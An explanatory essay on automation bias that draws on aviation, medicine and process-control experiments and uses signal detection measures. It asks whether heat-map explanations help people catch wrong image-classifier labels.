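# Automation bias and visual explanations: what aviation and medicine suggest about catching wrong image labels

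## Automation bias, heat maps and how error catching is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first measured it in flight simulators and later in medicine. It may also matter in image classification, where a computer program labels pictures. Researchers have built heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that counted most towards the program's answer, partly to reveal the program's mistakes. Yet when Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, asked online crowd workers to guess which wrong label a program had given to a picture, the workers who saw heat maps did worse than those who saw none, by roughly ten percentage points. Automation bias is an obvious possible explanation, but whether it is the right one depends on what the term covers and on exactly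 what the workers had to do.

### Automation bias and complacency

The strict sense of "automation bias" comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked on it with NASA in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut: the person accepts the machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it, and so makes a mistake whenever the output is wrong or missing.

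In *Automation*, a report on this research for NASA, Skitka separates two kinds of mistake. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it.

Software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions can lead to both omission and commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants overlooked 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than participants did with no such software (omission errors). Participants also acted on false alerts (commission errors). Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%.

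A person who accepts the label "teapot" for a photograph of a watering can makes a commission error, because the photograph shows that the label is wrong. An omission error requires a different setup, such as software that flags doubtful labels for review. A reviewer who looks only at the flagged pictures will miss any wrong label that the software didn't flag.

Some writers use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is adequate for policy, but it does not specify the cause. Someone may study a picture carefully, weigh the machine's label against it and still accept a wrong label. That person relied too much on the machine despite checking thoroughly. If every harmful effect of a machine's output counts as automation bias, then calling the crowd workers' drop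 "automation bias" does not explain it. The strict sense makes a testable claim that people use the output in place of their own search and judgement.

Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A supervisor who checks one label in fifty, when on average one in five is wrong, is complacent even on a day when the program makes no mistakes. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes complacency to manual tasks that compete for people's attention while they monitor the machine. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

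### From picture to label to heat map

An image classifier scores every name on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score as the label. It therefore labels a picture even when no name on the list fits. Shen and Huang trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a list of 1,000 names. Their classifier chose the right label about 79% of the time.

A saliency map, or heat map, marks the parts of an image rated most important to the classifier's output. The definition of importance varies by method, and Shen and Huang used three methods.

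Grad-CAM, the invention of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a coarse grid, 14 cells by 14 in two widely used networks, that records where in the image its pattern turned up. Grad-CAM takes the score for one label and computes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell, meaning how much the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly. The average of these gradients over a grid becomes the weight of that detector. The method then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

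map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is the grid of detector k, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result, stretched over the photograph, is a blurry patch of colour. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but is too coarse to show that the stripes mattered.

The map M(x) = ∂S/∂x shows how much a small change in each pixel of an image x would change the label's score S. Such maps look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the gradient can change sharply between two images that no human could tell apart. They therefore add random noise to many copies of the image, compute a map for each copy and average the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

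ExtremalPerturb, described by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, searches for the region of a given size that keeps the label's score highest when the rest of the image is blurred. It repeats the search at several sizes and takes the smallest region that still brings the score up to a chosen level, such as the score for the whole photograph. For one picture of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of it scored higher than the whole. Shen and Huang instead fixed the area at 20%, 40% and 50% and showed workers all three versions, so the visible region could include parts of the picture that the classifier did not need.

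None of these methods tests whether the label is right. A map marks the parts of a picture that support a label, and a wrong label usually has some support too. Selvaraju and colleagues say such explanations can be used to find a network's failures, and they print several mistakes that "seem justifiable" with the maps beside them. A map that makes a mistake look reasonable helps an engineer understand why the network failed, but it could easily hinder a person whose job is to reject wrong labels.

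Early tests of these maps did not establish whether they help people catch errors. Selvaraju and colleagues had 54 crowd workers compare maps from two networks, and the workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable. But the test used only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, so it could not measure error catching. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps largely by eye, reasoning that no ground truth exists to score them against. A map can pass this inspection because it highlights the object a person would have picked out.

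### Checking, deciding and guessing

Experiments on people and classifiers set at least three different tasks, and results from one do not carry over automatically to another.

In label checking, a person sees a picture and the classifier's label for it, and judges whether the label is right. The natural measure is the error-catching rate, the share of the classifier's wrong labels that the person rejects.

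A doctor who reads a scan with a program's suggestion beside it must make a diagnosis, and the suggestion is one piece of evidence for it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, describe two questions in such work, "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?", and argue that a recommendation on the screen merges the two. People can also err by ignoring good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

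Guessing which wrong label an algorithm chose is a more unusual task, because there is no machine output to accept or reject. Shen and Huang showed workers a photograph with its correct label, told them an algorithm had mislabeled it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. Random guessing would succeed one time in five, and knowing what the picture shows is not enough to do much better, since workers have to think about how a classifier might make a mistake.

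Checking a label can be very different from guessing it. In one of the pictures, the classifier had labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. A person checking that label can reject it by looking for a curtain, while a person guessing it must suspect that the network had learned to associate bathrooms with shower curtains. Good maps might help with one task but not the other. Fong and colleagues also point to findings that some gradient-based methods give the same map whichever output they are supposed to explain. Such a map could look sensible and still carry no information about which label the classifier chose.

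So a lower guessing score does not by itself mean that people would let more wrong labels through.

### What overall accuracy hides

Label checking has a measurement problem of its own. In an invented example, a classifier about as accurate as Shen and Huang's labels 100 pictures, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. Without heat maps, a person accepts 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. With heat maps, the same person accepts 95% and 60%.

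| Invented example | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong labels rejected, of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Error-catching rate | 60% | 40% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | −0.95 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns because, with the maps, the person accepts four more right labels but also misses four more wrong ones. Readers of a study that reported only accuracy would conclude that the maps made no difference. But the person catches a third fewer errors with the maps, which is a worse result if the person is there to catch errors.

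A better classifier makes the problem worse. Suppose 95 of the 100 labels were right and the person's acceptance rates stayed the same. With the maps, overall accuracy would rise from 88.5% to about 92%, but the person would catch two errors instead of three. Skitka reports a similar pattern in a simulated flight task, where students with an automated aid did better overall but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

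Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can separate two causes of error in such results. It assumes that each picture gives the person some sense of how well the label fits, and that the person accepts the label when this sense passes a threshold. Right labels tend to produce a stronger sense of fit than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. People can therefore make errors because the ranges overlap a great deal or because the threshold is badly placed. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that the proportion of correct answers does not separate these two causes.

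To separate them, let H be the share of right labels that the person accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong labels that the person accepts (the false-alarm rate). The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.90) is 1.28 and Z(0.40) is −0.25. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average right label and the average wrong label on the person's inner scale, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. When c is zero the person favours neither answer, when it is negative they lean towards accepting, and when it is positive they lean towards rejecting. In the invented example, d′ falls from 1.53 (1.28 + 0.25) without maps to 1.39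 (1.64 − 0.25) with them, while the criterion moves much further, from −0.51 to −0.95.

Most of the drop in errors caught comes from that second change. If the maps had left discrimination at 1.53, a person who accepted 95% of the right labels would have accepted about 54% of the wrong ones and caught about nine errors. The slight decrease in discrimination accounts for the remaining drop to eight.

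The distinction between willingness to report a fault and ability to see one matters because the two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to call an item faulty, and remedies that work on willingness would fail if they had instead become worse at seeing faults. Likewise, a warning or a change of incentives might help if heat maps make people too ready to accept labels, but people need better information if the maps make right and wrong labels look more alike.

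A leaning towards acceptance is not always a fault, because it can improve accuracy when four labels in five are right. In the invented example, a person with a d′ of 1.53 who wanted only the highest overall accuracy would set the criterion at about −0.90, accept about 55% of the wrong labels and judge about 85% of all labels correctly. Paying or praising checkers for accuracy alone therefore encourages them to let errors through. The criterion should be higher where accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one.

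Real experiments find shifts of this kind. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with no help and others with an AI aid that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation from the AI had a lower criterion than those without help, and the estimated shift was largest in the group whose recommendation came with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. The criterion in this study measures how ready people were to say that a theme was present, whatever the AI recommended. The study therefore supports the general point that groups with equal accuracy can make different patterns of errors, but it is weaker evidence on whether explanations make people accept wrong advice.

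Berger and colleagues apply d′ and the criterion to advice itself, counting acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. In their pooled data, when advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people accepted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. That works out to a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting both. In the four datasets where the AI also explained its answers, neither measure changed in a consistent direction.

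Many inspection studies treat the faulty item as the signal, so that a hit means catching an error. This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, which matters when comparing studies. The formulas also assume that the sense of fit follows a normal curve for both right and wrong labels, with equal spread. A simple yes-or-no experiment cannot test this, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread a particularly suspect assumption. If the spreads differ, a change in willingness can show up as a change in d′, so a difference as small as 1.53 versus 1.39 would be weak evidence that maps had damaged anyone's ability to tell right labels from wrong. The count of errors caught, 12 against 8, does not depend on these assumptions.

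## Pilots and students in flight simulators

Flight simulators suit the study of wrong machine advice because the experimenter can keep the instruments accurate while making the computer's messages wrong on chosen occasions. A participant who can read the gauges therefore has the information needed to catch a wrong message, whereas someone who accepts a wrong label on a photograph may not recognise the object.

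### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 40 undergraduates who had a computer aid with 40 who had none. The students took part one at a time, for course credit. Skitka describes the experiment at length in the report for NASA.

Each student completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, the task that needed the most constant attention. In another, a small square crossed a map, and the student had to press one button when it passed a red triangle and another when it passed a blue one. A third quarter held gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. The last quarter was for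 messages from the aid, which announced these events and recommended what to do, but only half the students received these messages.

The eight trials contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

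Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Since the events were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but the mean implies about 59%. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the study, also gives the error rate as 41%.)

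The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, so they caught about 35% of the errors. Only one student followed none, and 46% followed five or six. These results can't be compared with an unaided group, because students without the aid had no directives to follow.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores:

| Average correct responses | With aid | Without aid |
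|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other rows. Unaided students probably did so well on these events because some required no action, as when the aid reported a red gauge that was actually normal. The aid therefore led to about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. Students without the aid did better on the twelve events where it failed but not across all 100, although Skitka and colleagues write in their summary of the published article that these students outperformed those with the aid.

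The aided students averaged almost exactly 88, the score a student would have gotten by following every directive without looking at the gauges. They got between five and six of the twelve events right on which the aid failed, but they also got about five events wrong on which the aid was right.

The students underrated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain why they followed its wrong directives. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, but the true figure was 94% for both. Students who followed more wrong directives tended to feel more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66) and to believe more strongly that it made their responses more accurate (0.59).

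Students who thought the aid had failed more often tended to follow fewer wrong directives, as one would expect (the correlation was −0.44). Skitka finds these correlations "somewhat contradictory", because the students who thought the aid most reliable seemed to make the fewest errors. This looks like a misreading, since the questionnaire asked how often the aid had failed. Students gave their estimates after the trials, so the estimates may be a result of good checking rather than a cause of it, because students who catch wrong directives learn that the aid gives them.

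The joystick task limits how far the result applies to image labels, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to competing manual tasks of this kind. The aid did not free enough attention to improve tracking, and students with the aid found the session as hard as those without it. Someone who only has to check photographs might well miss less.

The kind of mistake an aid tends to make also matters. In the student experiment, missed events and wrong directives were equally common. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, separated the two in a simulated drone task, where 68 people used a collision-avoidance aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. They measured compliance (roughly, acting when the aid gives an alert) and reliance (not acting when it gives none). People complied more with the miss-prone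 aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms. Their trust fell by a similar amount with both, so asking about trust would not have revealed the difference. A classifier that labels every picture always gives an answer, so its errors are closer to false alarms. If the drone result carries over, checkers should grow warier as they meet wrong labels, provided they notice them.

### A false engine-fire message

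Students in simulator experiments have little at stake and no flying experience, but a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators besides the engine display could also show an engine fire. During the flight, the engine display falsely indicated a fire.

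Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. But the same pilots said in a later questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting it down was therefore a commission error by their own standard, and lack of knowledge cannot explain it.

The result comes from a single dramatic event, a fire warning, which pilots expect to act on quickly. It also doesn't show what the same pilots would have done with less automated equipment, though a separate experiment that Aviation Today mentions gives some idea. In that experiment, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

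When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots how they had reached their decisions, some "remembered" signs that would be expected in a real fire but had never appeared. People's own accounts of what they checked are therefore doubtful evidence. A pilot who recalls a confirming sign may have skipped the check and filled in the memory later, or may have looked and misread what was there. Skitka's written scenario studies examined the related question of whether people fail to look for other evidence or notice it and discount it.

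Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, hoping they would check more carefully, but this had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had tried the same remedy on two populations in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and also reported their result in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable. This limits the support for the remedy, because careful pilots may both feel responsible and check more. If so, an employer's announcement that staff will be held to account would change little.

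### A suggested route and its stated basis

The fire message stated the problem but gave no reasons. Aviation research offers much less evidence on displays that also indicate the basis of a message, as a heat map does for an image label. None of the experiments described here compared pilots given advice alone with pilots given the same advice and its reasons, though a few studies come close enough to be useful.

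Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer filled in the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route at the start of each case, and the experimenters read out its basis, "constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation".

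In the first two cases, the computer's suggestions were good, and they helped. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south around a storm, into headwinds. That route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding tool, 19 went north.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a risky eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it counted the predicted gap between the storms as safe, although summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable. One of the ten sketching pilots chose this route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically.

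Those numbers are small. If the design made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between one out of ten and four out of ten would appear about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. How the pilots reached their choices is more informative, because Layton and colleagues had them think aloud.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could ask for suggestions. Several drew a better route to the west but rejected it only because the forecast had moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

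Layton and colleagues reasonably consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this. Automation bias in the strict sense does not fit easily either, because these pilots had looked for evidence. They erred in weighing it, holding the alternative to a strict test but accepting the suggestion without an equally strict one.

The stated basis for the suggestion may have contributed. It included avoiding turbulence, and these pilots rejected the better route because of turbulence. But all the pilots could see the turbulence forecasts, and Layton and colleagues never gave the suggestion without its basis, so the effect of stating it is unknown.

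The line was also true, because the computer had looked for a route with no forecast turbulence or rain and had found one. But it didn't tell the pilots that the computer had ignored the chance of the forecast being wrong, which they needed to know. An accurate heat map can fail a label checker in the same way, by marking the pixels that led to a label without showing what the classifier overlooked.

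### Icing displays that report a state or give a command

A machine can also display what it has detected and leave the response to people. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, used a simulator that reproduced flight with ice on the aircraft to compare this kind of display with direct commands. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can require nearly opposite control movements, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other may make the situation worse.

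Nine commercial pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Each pilot made 20 landing approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. Each display was correct 70% of the time.

Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made it worse than having no aid, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the same experiment as part of a larger icing project, report stall rates of 30% without an aid, about 18% with accurate information and about 89% with inaccurate information.

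Taken at face value, those rates mean that an aid this unreliable did more harm than good. With 70% of the information correct, the average stall rate would be about 39%, compared with 30% for pilots with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even, assuming that pilots used a better aid in the same way. Skitka's aid was well above its own break-even point, so the students did better with it overall even though they followed most of its wrong directives.

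Some of the harm in the icing study may not be due to automation bias. The students could check any message against a gauge that was always right, but pilots in icing have poorer evidence. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe and the controls, but these signs can be hard to interpret. In a survey of 386 airline pilots by the same project, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, and Bragg and colleagues point out that pilots cannot always see every surface, such as the tailplane. A person who follows an aid because they have little other evidence has not necessarily neglected to check. Label checkers usually have better evidence because they can see the whole photograph.

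The advantage of the status display gives some reason to show people evidence and let them draw the conclusion. Bragg and colleagues explain that a command saves the crew the step from diagnosis to action. They would still use commands for urgent problems such as a stall, where a late response could be worse than an occasional wrong one, and status displays where there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. But a status display replaces the command and gives no reasons for it. The experiment had no group that saw both a command and a status display, which would be the equivalent of seeing a picture with both a label and a heat map.

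A later study, *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), tested an icing aid that gave advice and continually displayed its confidence in its own performance, including how that confidence had changed over time. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, pilots' trust matched the aid's performance better with this display than when they knew only its overall reliability. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to catch errors, but a confidence level doesn't give a reason for the advice. It shows pilots when to be suspicious, whereas users of a heat map have to work that out themselves.

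### Coloured highlights with and without a recommendation

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) comes closest among aviation studies to separating reasons from advice. In the study, 32 professional pilots chose where to land when a flight could not reach its destination. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information, and eight had only that. For another eight, the system also recommended up to three airports and coloured the table to show its criteria, with yellow where an airport barely met one and red where it failed. A third group of eight had the colours without any recommendation, and could see them during normal flight as well as in the emergency. The last eight had the colours during normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began.

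In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Its recommendation did not account for traffic, although many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. Four pilots whom the researchers consulted beforehand raised this problem without prompting. The researchers also told every participant that the AI used only the information in the table.

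| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations with colours | 6 of 8 |
| Colours only | 4 of 8 |
| Colours first, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The increase from one in eight to six in eight is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's test gives about a 4% probability of a gap at least that large if the recommendations and colours had no effect. This is a clear example of professionals following plausible advice and overlooking a problem they knew how to spot.

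The pilots who had only the colours are the most relevant to heat maps. Four of the eight also overlooked the traffic, even though they had no recommendation to follow. The researchers had given the other suitable airports slightly worse weather to make Hanover look attractive, and at least three pilots in this group gravitated towards airports without highlights. The colours may have drawn attention to the problems the system could detect and away from the traffic, which it could not detect. If so, marking the evidence can mislead people even when the system makes no recommendation. But one of the eight pilots with the plain table overlooked the traffic too, and a difference this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The pilots with colours also had the system running before the emergency, while those with the plain table did not.

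Three of the eight pilots who saw the colours first and the recommendations later overlooked the traffic, half as many as with recommendations from the start. Zhang and colleagues had expected such an advantage because they thought a pilot who already knows the situation reasons forward to a decision, while one who starts from a recommendation reasons backward to justify it. The groups were so small that the difference is only weak evidence that they were right. Most heat-map displays show the label and the map together, so viewers can't study the map before seeing the label.

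The recommendation system also let pilots edit its criteria, and some did so when their favourite airport was not on the list. They relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant until the system recommended the airport they wanted, then took the recommendation as confirmation. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his preferred airport, and he then thought further about his decision.

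## Whether people fail to check or discount what they see

Most of the flight experiments recorded how people responded to a wrong message but not what they looked at before responding. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning may never have looked at the other engine instruments. Or the pilot may have looked at them without noticing that the readings were normal, or noticed and decided that the computer was more likely to be right.

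The three accounts are that people fail to check, that they discount what they see, and that they look without taking it in. Automation bias in the strict sense covers the first and third, but it fits discounting poorly, because someone who discounts a gauge has at least weighed it. The remedies also differ. A reminder to read the gauges may help people who skip them, but it won't help people who read them and don't believe what they show.

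### Written scenarios with stated reliabilities

Skitka tried to separate discounting from failing to check by making sure that everyone saw all the information. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and ordinary gauges disagreed, and answered questions to confirm that they knew what each recommended. They then chose between the two repeatedly as the stated reliabilities changed. If people discount gauges, they should favour the computer even when they know what the gauges recommend.

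In the aircraft scenario, the students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, covering every combination of three reliabilities for the computer (50%, 80% or 90%), the same three for the gauges, and a near or distant airport. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. Because both sources had the same reliabilities equally often, a student with no preference would average zero.

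Two more scenarios, with different students, concerned a car with engine trouble and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

| Scenario | Students | Mean choice | Standard deviation | Choices that followed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 50.5% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 49.5% |
| Nuclear reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 52% |

None of the means differs reliably from zero. In the aircraft scenario, the margin of error runs from about −0.07 to 0.09. This is compatible with students following the computer in 46% to 55% of choices, which rules out a strong average preference. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges.

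An average of zero could still hide two opposed groups, and the aircraft scores did cluster around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka takes this as a sign that some students systematically preferred the computer and others the gauges. But the clusters may only reflect how students settled ties, because the two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in ties would choose the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, averaging +0.33. A student who broke ties in favour of the gauges would average −0.33.

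The car and reactor scenarios were also designed to test whether people prefer acting to doing nothing. In earlier experiments, the computer had typically recommended action when the gauges indicated that none was needed, so people who preferred to act would have seemed to favour the computer. For half the students in the car scenario, the computer warned that there was no oil pressure and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer detected none. The reactor scenario varied the source of the warning in the same way.

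In both scenarios, students tended to follow whichever source indicated a need for action. They shut the reactor down a little over two-thirds of the time, whether the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed (mean choice 0.36 and −0.38, respectively). They were most inclined to shut it down when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they leaned towards stopping only when in a safe neighbourhood.

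Skitka calls this an action bias, but some of it looks like reasonable caution. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand and the two sources err independently, it is now about 31% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). Few people would accept that risk of a radioactive leak to avoid cutting off a town's electricity for a few hours. The same caution could explain some of the engine shutdowns after a false fire warning, without any special deference to computers.

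The students showed no overall preference, and Skitka concludes from this that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they discount them. This argument by elimination leaves out a third possibility, that people look at the other sources without taking in what they show. The students had to state what the gauges showed before they could choose, so they could not skip the gauges or miss what they meant. The results therefore count against discounting but do not favour either of the other explanations.

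A written scenario is limited even as evidence against discounting, because the students knew exactly how reliable both sources were, had nothing else to attend to and faced no real consequences. In a cockpit, people usually have to estimate how far to trust each instrument, and they may estimate badly. This objection about estimating trust doesn't apply to the 80 students in the simulated flight task, though, since those with the aid knew that their gauges were always right and still followed most of the aid's wrong directives.

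### What operators opened before they acted

A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology directly recorded what people checked. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, an alarm normally came on and a computer aid named the cause. Before ordering a repair, the student could compare the diagnosis with tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading appeared only when the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could tell from the log of clicks which readings each student had opened. They had worked out in advance which readings a student would need to test each diagnosis.

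The students trained for several hours before the experiment. They knew that the aid could fail, and the experimenters warned them to cross-check it. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work. The aid gave wrong diagnoses only when there was a real fault that needed some repair, so a preference for action cannot explain why the students accepted them.

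In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied 23 students whose aid gave eleven correct diagnoses and then a false one. The false diagnosis led 74% of the students to order the wrong repair. About 80% of that group had not opened all the readings needed to test the diagnosis, while about 20% had. During the first nine correct diagnoses, students who would later follow the false one opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who would catch it.

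The evidence so far supports the idea that people fail to check, but a larger experiment by the same group produced a different pattern. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. In the other three, the aid either only named the fault, also recommended what to do, or also carried out the response once the student approved it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one.

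Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. The type of aid made no clear difference, with six, seven and five students respectively following the false diagnosis, but groups of 14 are too small to show anything except a large effect.

Eleven of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, so they either discounted what they saw or did not take it in. While the aid was right, the students who later caught the false diagnosis and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the aid gave the false diagnosis, those who caught it slowed down markedly, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who missed it never noticed that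 the readings contradicted the diagnosis. This is plausible, since someone who saw a contradiction and decided to ignore it would probably hesitate a little.

To test this more directly, the group ran another experiment with 88 students, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first described in *Misuse of automation*. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis. The student then had to say what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. By comparing these answers with the log, the group could distinguish all three accounts.

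Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed, and four had opened it all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student had opened everything and could describe the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they needed.

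| Experiment | Students with an aid | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, three aids | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

The last column depends on how much people check, so it does not measure a fixed human tendency. In the experiment with three aids, students opened about 93% of the necessary readings while the aid was working, whereas those in the study by Bahner and colleagues opened about 60% of the relevant ones. Where nearly everyone checks, most of the remaining errors will come from people who checked. Still, the column shows that opening the evidence protects less than one might hope.

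In the experiment with three aids, 11 of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had consulted several sources before deciding. This is a problem for Skitka's suggestion that systems should encourage or even require people to do so.

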